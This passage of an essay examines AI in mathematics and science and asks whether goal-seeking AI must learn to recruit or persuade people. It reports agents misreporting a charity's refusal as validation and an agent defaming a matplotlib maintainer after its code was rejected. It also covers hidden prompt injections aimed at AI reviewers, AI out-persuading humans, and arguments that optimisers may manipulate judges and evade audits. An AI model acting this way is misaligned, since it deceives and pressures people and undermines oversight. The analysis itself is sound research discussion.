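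The words "checked in Lean" can also lead people to believe things that Lean never checked. In October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it did, so anyone misled had assumed that it covered the whole paper.

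The 3-SAT proofs have a smaller version of the same gap. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Novaknown quotes Anthropic's statement that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Neither point undermines the disproof of the hypothesis. Anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false can read the formal statement and its definitions and ignore the printed paper.

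### Proofs for readers

In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He had done roughly what a proof checker does, without gaining that intuition.

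In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agreed that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. On this view, a proof that everyone accepts but nobody understands has not served its purpose.

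People who work on AI proofs seem to agree that the proofs still need to be made easier to understand. The archive Hexagon labels Anthropic's 3-SAT paper "Human understanding: some parts". *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler proof a month after the first, and a headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes mathematicians racing to simplify AI proofs. Writing a simpler version takes some idea of what readers know and where they will get stuck, though the kernel does not need such a version.

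In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) extend this argument to all of science. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. People should use the answers, they say, but a society that relied on them could not explain why its vaccines worked, or carry on if it lost the oracle. They count a finding as understood only if members of the scientific community can explain, defend and contest it. They want papers to label a result as merely verified if it passes an accepted check but doesn't meet this standard.

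Scientists have always relied on things they did not understand, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that somebody else usually understood them and could be questioned. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer in the 1970s, mathematicians debated whether it was a proof at all, and came to accept it partly because people had designed its strategy. An AI proof may have no strategy that any person knows.

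Heidari and Mohseni concede that explaining results that already work takes resources away from finding new ones, but they defend doing so because they see understanding as an aim of science in its own right. This will not persuade someone who values theorems only for what follows from them. They also make a practical case: people who understand nothing cannot notice when a system they depend on goes wrong. Both arguments are about what people should want from science. An AI that needed a lemma for its next calculation could use a verified one without waiting for anybody to understand it.

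People still decide what gets published and who gets credit. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow expected that once machines checked proofs, referees could spend their time deciding whether a theorem deserved publication. An author's name can sway that judgement, so the Matthew effect would persist in journals even if machines checked correctness perfectly.

By late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. The kernel cannot settle who deserves credit, because it does not record whose idea a proof was. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough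 amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reported rumours about the origins of a proof that OpenAI announced in September, and the company's denial. According to The Week's *Proof* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge accuse OpenAI of using their unpublished work.

Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has since posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with Claude. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Math*, the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided who should get its $1 million prize, because the prize rules predate AI.

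### Laboratory findings

If a proof is sound, it does not matter how the mathematician came by the idea. Mo (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of neural networks that found patterns in data about knots. Nobody could follow how the networks found them, but this did not matter because mathematicians then proved the theorems that the patterns suggested. An experiment has no equivalent of a proof, so how the work was done is part of the evidence.

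In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October the new system's function was still unknown. That month CNN reported, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputed how new the discovery was. Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, Anthropic said that it had not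 trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

This is a contest over credit, like the one between Diesel and the engineers who finished his engine. Both sides agree that the enzymes exist, and other biologists can look for the same sequences. But whether one search drew on the other also affects the strength of the evidence. The two groups' results count as separate findings only if neither relied on the other, and in that case they confirm each other, as Schally's work on pigs confirmed Guillemin's on sheep.

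Mo argued in July 2026 that scientists accept one another's imperfect explanations because a colleague can be questioned, has a reputation to lose and may face sanctions for misconduct. An AI agent has no career at stake, and its explanation may not reflect what it did. Mo therefore wants "observable workflows" to replace personal accountability. Software would automatically record every prompt, output and decision, and link each conclusion to the data behind it. A named person would still answer for the result.

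Such a record could test Mestre's suspicion, since it would show what people had told the agents to look for. It would not show whether the Copenhagen work had reached the model through its training, which would take different records. Mo also cites an evaluation that found two automated research systems had picked favourable benchmarks and let test data leak into training. The evaluators needed the logs and code to find these problems, which a reader of the finished papers could easily have missed.

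The proposal has gaps. Agents can run for weeks, so nobody could read all their logs. Mo suggests automatic checks for most work, samples for some, and full human review only where the stakes are high, but somebody has to decide which work that is. The logs also record only what the agent did, so finding out what the molecules do still takes an experiment. Mo cites a test of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein shapes, on 74 structures from one family of cell receptors. The program got the receptors' overall shape right but often put the molecule that binds to them in the wrong place.

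Laboratories can test only a small share of such predictions, so somebody has to choose which ones. People's support matters here because a prediction that interests nobody may never be tested. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) argues that journals face a similar problem, since human referees cannot keep up with manuscripts written by machines.

According to Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, most automated research systems still leave it to people to set the question and judge the finished result. In between, the agent may not consult anyone. The researchers gave one agent a tool for asking its user questions and encouraged its use. Over ten research tasks, the agent asked one question, and it tended to make assumptions when it lacked something it needed. This was a small test of a small model, but it suggests that an agent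 can leave people out because nothing prompts it to ask.

### Medicines and machines in use

A result can be useful before anyone fully understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni point out that the same is still true of lithium. De Millo and colleagues describe how programmers preferred the Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm to the unreversed version for years because it worked better in practice, before anyone had proved that it should. Their test for a program that planned the synthesis of chemicals was whether it synthesised the chemical.

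A proof does not bring users either. The 3-SAT result changed what theorists believe, but engineers can ignore it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical programs already use. Even if the hidden constant in the formula for its running time were one and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 97 per cent of the exponent for trying every assignment.

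A clinical trial can replace much of the persuasion a new medicine would otherwise need, because it measures what happens to patients whatever the inventor's reputation. But patients must still agree to take part and someone must agree to pay before the trial can start, and afterwards a regulator must approve the drug and doctors must choose to prescribe it. Good results help at each step but don't guarantee agreement. Ministers cancelled the TSR2 aircraft, for example, even though it flew well.

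Too much acceptance can also be dangerous. De Millo and colleagues feared that engineers who believed a program could not fail would remove the safeguards they had added when they were less sure, making its failures worse. They called this the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a language made for verification, had already written that they made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs should not have any.

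People also keep changing what they want from a machine. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. De Millo and colleagues contrast algorithms, whose specifications may hold for centuries, with working software, whose specifications can change by the day. A checker can show that a payroll program meets its specification, but someone still has to ask the railway whether the pay rates have changed.

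## AI systems that have hired, persuaded or pressed people

Since 2025, AI agents have tried to do some of the work of finding people when a result still needs them. They have invited strangers to events, offered paid jobs, submitted code to volunteer programmers and argued with voters. People helped the agents in almost every case, so it matters which parts of the recruiting the agents did themselves.

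### Attendees and donors

AI Village, a project of the website AI Digest, gives several AI models a computer each, an internet connection and a shared group chat, and sets them a goal. The first goal was to raise money for charity, and the staff let the agents choose the next one. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents proposed an interactive story. When the staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, the agents took an idea from Twitter and added an in-person celebration of the story with 100 people.

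The agents worked on the project for 33 days in May and June 2025, according to its log, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. OpenAI's o3 was responsible for finding a venue. It sent one email to a venue in 26 days and relied on a budget that did not exist. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with a venue that turned out to cost $7,500. The staff then told the agents to stop looking and pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

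Then o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that nobody had compiled. It told Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with that name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although visitors to the chat kept telling them there were none. When one agent tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, it found the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Each agent copied the claim that the list existed into its memory, and the copies then served as evidence for one another. Greenberg had found a similar pattern in papers on muscle disease.

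Two days before the event, the agents assumed nobody had signed up, until one opened the form and found eight names. By then, visitors had taught them to paste the form's link instead of retyping it, which had produced broken addresses. Sonnet asked on Twitter for a host, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. By the recap's count, 23 people came on 18 June and voted on how the story should continue while Schiavo read it aloud. The agents had written the story, built the form and publicised the event, but people had solved most of the practical problems.

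Newer models attempted something similar in June 2026. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a summary written by an AI model, agents including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had less than a week to organise an evening in San Francisco. They produced schedules, flyers, games and web applications, and caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. Schiavo, whom the staff had assigned to help this time, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening. More than 70 people signed up, some of them after AI Digest promoted the event in its newsletter, and 15 came. The agents prepared the event far better than those in 2025 had, but this did not bring more people. They also had much less time, so the result doesn't show that newer models are worse at drawing a crowd.

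The 2025 agents raised $1,984, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. The 2026 agents raised $510, although they made several websites and a promotional video. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience. Most of the 2025 money came from people who were following the agents and could join the chat to help. By 2026 the staff had closed the chat to visitors, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

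*$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post by one of the 2026 agents (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), mentions that they also worked under a rule against unsolicited outreach to people. They promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents, which could help the charity only if a person happened to read what they wrote. On one small blogging site for agents, a single Claude model wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

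The staff had a reason to restrict outreach. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Some of the emails promoted a tool the agents had built to check whether people qualified for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, replied, and two of its representatives separately declined. One agent then told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool. Dozens of emails later, the agents were describing it as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

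In Latour's terms, the agents acted as spokesmen for Heifer, an ally that had already refused, and one call to Heifer would have exposed them. They had also made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' reasoning. One agent's memory contained both the refusal and the claim of support.

AI agents have also recruited people for research. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes agents that tried in 2025 to run an experiment on human subjects. One agent designed a study with 90 conditions and 126 participants, and in their recruitment forms the agents promised money and confidentiality they could not provide. Staff asked the agents to reconsider and reminded them that they could use Twitter. Thirty-nine people answered the final survey, but the agents had left out the experimental condition, so the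 survey could not test anything.

### Paid workers

An agent with money can avoid much of this trouble, because a paid worker doesn't have to care about the project. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people through software and holds the payment until someone approves the work. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers, and by December 2026 its front page advertised more than 787,000 profiles. These profiles are only offers to work, though, and the page gives no figure for completed jobs.

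The best evidence about the jobs comes from the site's first weeks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 had been posted through software rather than the website. A person can use the same software, so this does not prove that an AI agent wrote them, but some accounts posted faster than a person normally types. The busiest published 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

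The median listing attracted 29 applicants and offered $25 per worker. But the 303 listings had 12,049 places, and by every count in the study workers had filled fewer than 3 per cent of them. Posters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no worker on record. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the task, sent a screenshot as proof, and was neither accepted nor paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters get the work done at the application stage and then close the listing.

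Some of the software listings show what an agent might use a person for. One was for someone to hand over a particular item at a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and included the line "I need a body". An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posted seven programming and design jobs. Other listings were for help with fraud, impersonation or manipulating social media. The researchers estimated that seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 suspect listings, with one false alarm.

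Workers had no reliable way to find out who was hiring them. The site's records described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every listing posted through software. So a worker could join an AI agent's project without knowing it, and without anyone having to persuade them to work for an AI.

Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the study covers one site on one day, so it cannot show how common such listings are elsewhere. They also found no general standard, as of August 2026, for recruiting people, paying them and checking their work across institutions. Agents have advertised for workers on RentAHuman and many people have applied, but there is little public evidence of finished work.

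### Peers and gatekeepers

Some people will not cooperate for money. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting tool for the programming language Python, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In early 2026 he and his colleagues were receiving many poor contributions written with AI, so they required every new piece of code to have a human contributor who could show that they understood it.

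In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib slightly faster. The change answered a request that the project had labelled as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the submission. The agent then searched the web for information about him and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and defending "his little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. The AI Incident Database dates the episode to 11 February.

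The pressure did not work. The agent apologised in the discussion of its code and in a post, but it kept submitting changes to other projects. Shambaugh still thinks an attack like this could succeed against someone with more to hide. He also worries that other AI systems, such as one that screens job applicants, will find the attack and treat it as information about him.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. A follow-up post on The Shamblog reprints the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and had switched it between models from several companies. They said they neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. When the agent reported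 comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After complaints about the attack, they told it to act more professionally and left it running for six more days.

A short file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the instructions "Don't stand down" and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down was added. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a person was posing as an AI at 5 per cent. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and wrote long posts faster than a person could have researched them, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, and nobody outside has seen the agent's full logs.

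Under Matplotlib's rule, the agent could contribute only if a person who understood the change vouched for it. The obvious candidate was its operator, who had told it not to ask. The agent did the technical part and then tried to overcome the refusal by shaming the maintainer. By comparison, West had quietly got round a refusal at Data General by finding a vice-president who would pay.

In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe a conference they organised in October 2025 that required every paper to have an AI as its main author. It received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI models reviewed each complete submission, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

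Human authors reported how much of the work the AI had done. Papers produced almost entirely by AI at every stage made up 23 per cent of complete submissions and 15 per cent of those accepted. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. The evidence is weak, because seven such papers were accepted where equal acceptance rates would have given about eleven, and chance could easily produce that gap.

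Among the AI reviewers, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 6, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. Two submissions contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both. In more than half of the papers, an automatic check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented. An author who cites a nonexistent paper is claiming an ally, much as the Village agents did with Heifer.

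This conference set out to welcome AI authors, so acceptance there is weak evidence of how AI-led papers would fare elsewhere. Bianchi and colleagues explain that other journals and conferences barred AI co-authors at the time, and that researchers often hid how much they had used AI.

### The public

The strongest evidence that AI systems can win people over comes from experiments in which researchers recruited the audience for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated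 to politics.

The human persuaders became more formidable as the research went on.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues and had about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
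| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two more sessions of 4 hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters could earn prizes of up to £1,000, and the coaching tool showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but coaching made no statistically significant difference. None of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments did reliably better than the AI. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a person.

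A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers then made the AI write about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI wins by supplying more information faster. The limit changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The debaters made about 50% more factual claims after coaching, but this didn't help them much.

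This advantage may depend on the conversation being typed. The experiments did not test speech, where listeners cannot take in 300 words in a second, or meetings between people who already know each other. Latour's laboratory head did much of his recruiting in person, over lunch or breakfast.

In the last experiment, the AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour, to raise real donations to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. A few months earlier, AI Village's agents had raised only $510 with much the same generation of models, but they had to find their own donors, whereas Hackenburg's team supplied people for the AI to talk to. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on both what people did and what they said they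 believed.

Outside an experiment, people can refuse to talk. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain about being approached on political subjects. They found the approach less acceptable and felt it more as a threat to their freedom when the aim was to persuade them. People in Britain were also less willing to take part. Americans were less willing too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

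### Keeping people's support

Funders and users have to support a project for months or years, far longer than a 14-minute conversation, but some of the conversation's effect does last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion after a chat with GPT-4o remained a month later, without further contact with the model.

Latour's fact-builders also had to satisfy several groups at once, each with its own reasons for joining. The AI project that has come closest to this is probably a Village goal from February 2026, which gave the agents five days to adopt a park and get it cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, another AI-written summary, describes how the agents chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco using public complaints about litter. They needed volunteers in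 both cities, and in San Francisco they also needed the parks department.

The agents sent out formal requests for human helpers and got no replies. An article they had written on why parks get dirty was more effective, and one volunteer gave it as her reason for signing up. A woman called Alice found the project on her own, publicised it on Tumblr and began to organise her own group. She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia without being asked, the first clean-up the project could document. Thirteen people signed up, ten of them for the Bronx. One agent discovered that the instructions for Devoe Park gave an address three miles away, and the others corrected it across dozens of files.

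Alice resembles the people in Latour's translation model, who take up a project for their own reasons. On Tumblr she wrote that it was what she had always wanted AI to be. The agents had given her something to join, but she did most of the recruiting that followed. The agents did worse with the one institution involved, San Francisco's parks department. It replied that it needed three to four weeks' notice, and the agents postponed the clean-up there and concentrated on the Bronx.

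No AI agent in these cases has kept several groups with different interests in one project for months, as Pasteur did with farmers, vets and hygienists, or won back supporters who had left. The tests may explain this as much as the agents' abilities do. AI Village now changes its agents' goals about once a week, so they rarely have to deal with a volunteer who loses interest or a department that takes a month to answer. The record of the park project stops before the day the Bronx volunteers were due to meet.

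## Must an AI that pursues technical goals become a recruiter?

AI agents have so far been poor at keeping people's support, but further training may make them better at it. According to actor-network theory, engineers succeed by enrolling allies. If that is right, a company that trains an AI to succeed at engineering may also be unintentionally training it to win people over.

### The argument in four steps

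1. The goal includes uptake. The AI's task is a vaccine that protects people or an engine that factories run, and a correct design on paper would not count as success.
2. Uptake depends on people, who can refuse to fund, test, approve, buy or use the result.
3. A strong optimiser, meaning a system that searches widely for whatever makes success likelier, acquires any skill that raises its chance of success.
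4. So the AI learns to recruit people.

Steps 1 and 2 put an AI in the role of Latour's fact-builder. They depend only on the modest reading of his first principle, that a result nobody uses has no effect.

Step 3 comes from AI safety research. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that gaining control over one's surroundings, including the people in them, helps with almost any other goal. They say persuasion is useful to an AI agent because it needs people to act for it in the physical world until robots are as dexterous and common as people. In a strict hierarchy, the agent has to persuade only the leaders, who direct everyone else. They add that persuasion is also risky for the agent, since each failed attempt may reveal part of its plan.

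They are worried about AI systems with harmful goals, but step 3 works the same way for harmless ones. An AI whose only goal was to rid a country of malaria would also do better if it could persuade health ministers.

People have objected to the argument at different points.

| Objection | Step it denies |
|---|---|
| The goal can stop at the technical result | Step 1 |
| A machine can check some results, such as formal proofs | Step 2, but only for whether the result is correct |
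| Human colleagues can do the recruiting | Step 3, because the AI would gain little from the skill |
| Designers can keep knowledge of people out of the system | Step 3, because the AI could not acquire the skill |
| An AI can make predictions without pursuing anything | Step 1, because there is no goal |
| The AI can recruit by honest evidence | None; it accepts step 4 and denies that this is a danger |

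### A toy model

How much recruiting an AI should do depends on how readily people accept its results without being recruited. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers, not estimates.

An AI has a fixed amount of effort. It spends a share $x$ on technical work and the rest, $1-x$, on recruiting. The chance that its result is sound is $x$. People accept the result unasked with chance $a$, and if they would not have done so, recruiting wins them over with chance $1-x$. The AI succeeds if the result is sound and people accept it, so its chance of success is

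$$S = x\,\bigl(a + (1-a)(1-x)\bigr) = x - (1-a)x^2.$$

The slope of this curve is $1 - 2(1-a)x$. Setting it to zero gives the best share of technical work, $x = \frac{1}{2(1-a)}$. If that is more than 1, the AI should do only technical work.

| Chance that people accept unasked ($a$) | Best share of technical work ($x$) | Success at that share | Success with no recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
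| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.417 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When people are reluctant, with $a = 0.2$, the AI should spend more than a third of its effort on recruiting, which raises its chance of success by more than half. At $a = 0.4$, recruiting adds less than two percentage points. Once $a$ reaches 0.5, the AI should not recruit, because it would lose more in the quality of its work than it would gain in acceptance.

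The assumption that effort is fixed matters most. A company can run more copies of an AI, so recruiting need not reduce its technical work. If it didn't, recruiting would help whenever $a$ was less than 1, and the threshold at 0.5 would disappear. A model that had already learned to persuade people during training would be close to this case.

The model also places recruiting after the technical work, but Diesel needed a workshop and João needed critics, so for them recruiting was part of what made a result sound. Good work can, however, make people more willing to accept it, as the diesel engine's efficiency eventually did, which favours technical effort. Recruiting can also backfire, as the attack on a matplotlib maintainer did when it brought complaints.

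### Leaving the recruiting to colleagues

Suppose human colleagues find the money and the users, raising $a$ from 0.2 to 0.9. An AI that does only technical work then has a 0.9 chance of success. If it spent a tenth of its effort on recruiting, that chance would fall to about 0.82. The AI is in the same position as the collaborator in Latour's logbook, who could stay at her bench because the boss was away winning people over.

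On this view, the goal does include uptake, and uptake depends on people, but the AI itself doesn't gain from being able to recruit. Many AI systems already work this way, with people choosing the problems and announcing the results.

But the colleagues' support can change. An AI at the bench still needs to convince the people it works with, as West's engineers had to convince one another, though this is a much smaller task than winning over strangers. If the colleagues leave or lose interest, $a$ drops back towards 0.2 and recruiting becomes worthwhile again. Anyone who wants an AI to stay at the bench therefore has to make sure that somebody competent is doing the recruiting, which nobody was doing for the matplotlib agent.

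### Where the goal stops

A designer can also leave uptake out of the goal. If success means only that the result is sound, then $S = x$, and the AI should put all its effort into technical work however reluctant people are. For example, "find a molecule that blocks this protein" can be achieved without uptake, but "cure this disease" requires it.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very capable AI could be many services, each with a limited task, instead of one agent with broad aims. Applying this to AI systems that give advice, he argues that optimising advice for its results favours manipulating the client's decisions, but optimising for results conditioned on the client's actions does not.

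Let $v$ be the value of a plan if the client carries it out, and $p$ the chance that the client agrees to it. An adviser optimised for results maximises $p \times v$. Suppose the client has a 0.3 chance of accepting a plan worth 10 and a 0.8 chance of accepting one worth 6. The adviser recommends the worse plan, because it scores 4.8 and the better plan scores 3. It would do better still if it could talk the client into the better plan, since raising that plan's $p$ to 0.6 would bring its score to 6. Both moves depend on knowing what the client will agree to, and an adviser optimised only for $v$ gains nothing from either. It can, as Drexler suggests, set out several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks.

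Designers who take this route have to limit the AI's resources as well as its goal. Guillemin needed millions of sheep brains before he had any result for others to accept. An AI whose only goal is to find the molecule may still benefit from more laboratory time or computing power, which people control. Without a fixed budget, it would have a reason to recruit the people who supply these resources, though not people to use its results.

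The people who pay for AI may also want more than a sound result. A drug company wants patients to take the drug, and AI Village told its agents to get a park cleaned, so these goals depended on people acting from the start. Even when developers avoid such goals, Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". If clients choose the adviser that sounds most convincing, they select for persuasiveness even though nobody gave the advisers that aim.

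### Honest evidence and manipulation

Some people would accept all four steps and see no harm in them. Good scientists recruit people by showing them evidence, and an AI could do the same.

It also helps here to ask whether an ally would still support the claim if it were false, the question that separates the Professor's chromatograph from Stalin's officials. Honest persuasion gives people reasons they would not have if the result were unsound, while manipulation would work equally well for a bad result. Szilard's warning about a German bomb was honest in this sense, but the route that led directors to pay for research on a single pore was not.

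The toy model shows why an AI might not choose honest methods on its own initiative. Honest recruiting and manipulation both make people more likely to accept sound results, but manipulation also makes them more likely to accept unsound ones. $S$ counts only the sound results that people accept, so it is the same for both methods. An AI that maximises $S$ therefore has no reason to prefer honesty, and it has a reason to manipulate people if that takes less effort.

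The preference for honesty would have to come from somewhere else. Designers could lower the AI's score for every unsound result that people accept, but someone would have to identify those results. The AI could also have a practical reason to be honest if people were likely to discover the truth and withdraw their support. That reason is stronger for engines than for genetics, where failures take much longer to show.

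The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters don't settle the question. Supplying more information faster might also help a false claim, because a reader can't check it all in time, even though it sounds like honest persuasion.

An honest recruiter also needs a model of how people think and decide. A doctor who wants to reassure a patient has to know what the patient fears, and someone simplifying a proof has to know its readers. Keeping an AI ignorant of people to prevent manipulation would also make it worse at explaining itself.

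### Keeping human models out

Some safety researchers think this drawback may be worth accepting. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine that a highly capable AI has designed a transit system for a new city. Its operators first test the AI on invented cities. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements in their favour. Whether the operators should trust the designs depends partly on whether the AI has a model of people's judgement. If it doesn't, a design that looks good to people probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the AI may have fitted the design to win their approval, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

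The effect can be large. Suppose that half of all candidate designs are good, and that judges approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Nine out of ten approved designs are then good. If an AI that understands the judges can get 60 per cent of its bad designs approved, only six out of ten approved designs are good, even though the judges are as careful as before. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any judge whom the AI has learned to predict.

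Kumar and Garrabrant say the operators need an independent audit, one that draws on something the AI did not optimise for. They compare it to an exam, where a mark shows how well a student knows the subject unless the student studied only past papers, in which case it shows how well they take tests. They accept that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem, because engineers who reject a bad design, adjust the system and try again are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. But the engineers do this far less often than an AI that tests every draft against its own model of the judges.

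They also worry that modelling people is close to manipulating them, so a small design error could turn one into the other. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant explained this worry differently. He thought researchers might one day look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he had no hope that they could tell whether it was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. If he is right, a ban on all thinking about people is the only rule an inspector could enforce.

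Shah replied that good oversight teaches a system about people. A physics system learns little about humans from an overseer who checks only its final answers. It learns much more if the overseer also corrects its reasoning, because there is no neutral standard for good reasoning and the corrections reflect the overseer's own habits of thought. Shah thought this kind of oversight could make AI much safer, and that a ban on human models would rule it out. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply what a physics system learns about people by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add perhaps 1 per cent for a sales system, which has to understand customers anyway. His point was that the task affects how much a system learns about people more than the training method does.

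He also doubted that such a system would stay ignorant of people. A STEM system only somewhat smarter than people might be safe because it knew too little about them to deceive them. But a vastly more capable system with goals would have a reason to get more resources, and so to learn about the people who control them, which it could do quickly. This repeats step 3 of the argument and suggests that keeping human models out would delay recruiting without ruling it out.

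Garrabrant did not claim that the approach was likely to work. He wanted researchers to explore it because it carried different kinds of risk from oversight, and he was not satisfied with any of the existing plans. Both men saw some value in steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from marketing.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger included a version of the idea, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train the system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its workings to make sure that it was modeling nothing else. Shah cited the protein program AlphaFold as evidence that AI can do at least some superhuman scientific work this way. A STEM AI would be the extreme case of the bench worker. People would have to choose its problems, explain its answers and find users for them, because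 its training would cover none of those tasks.

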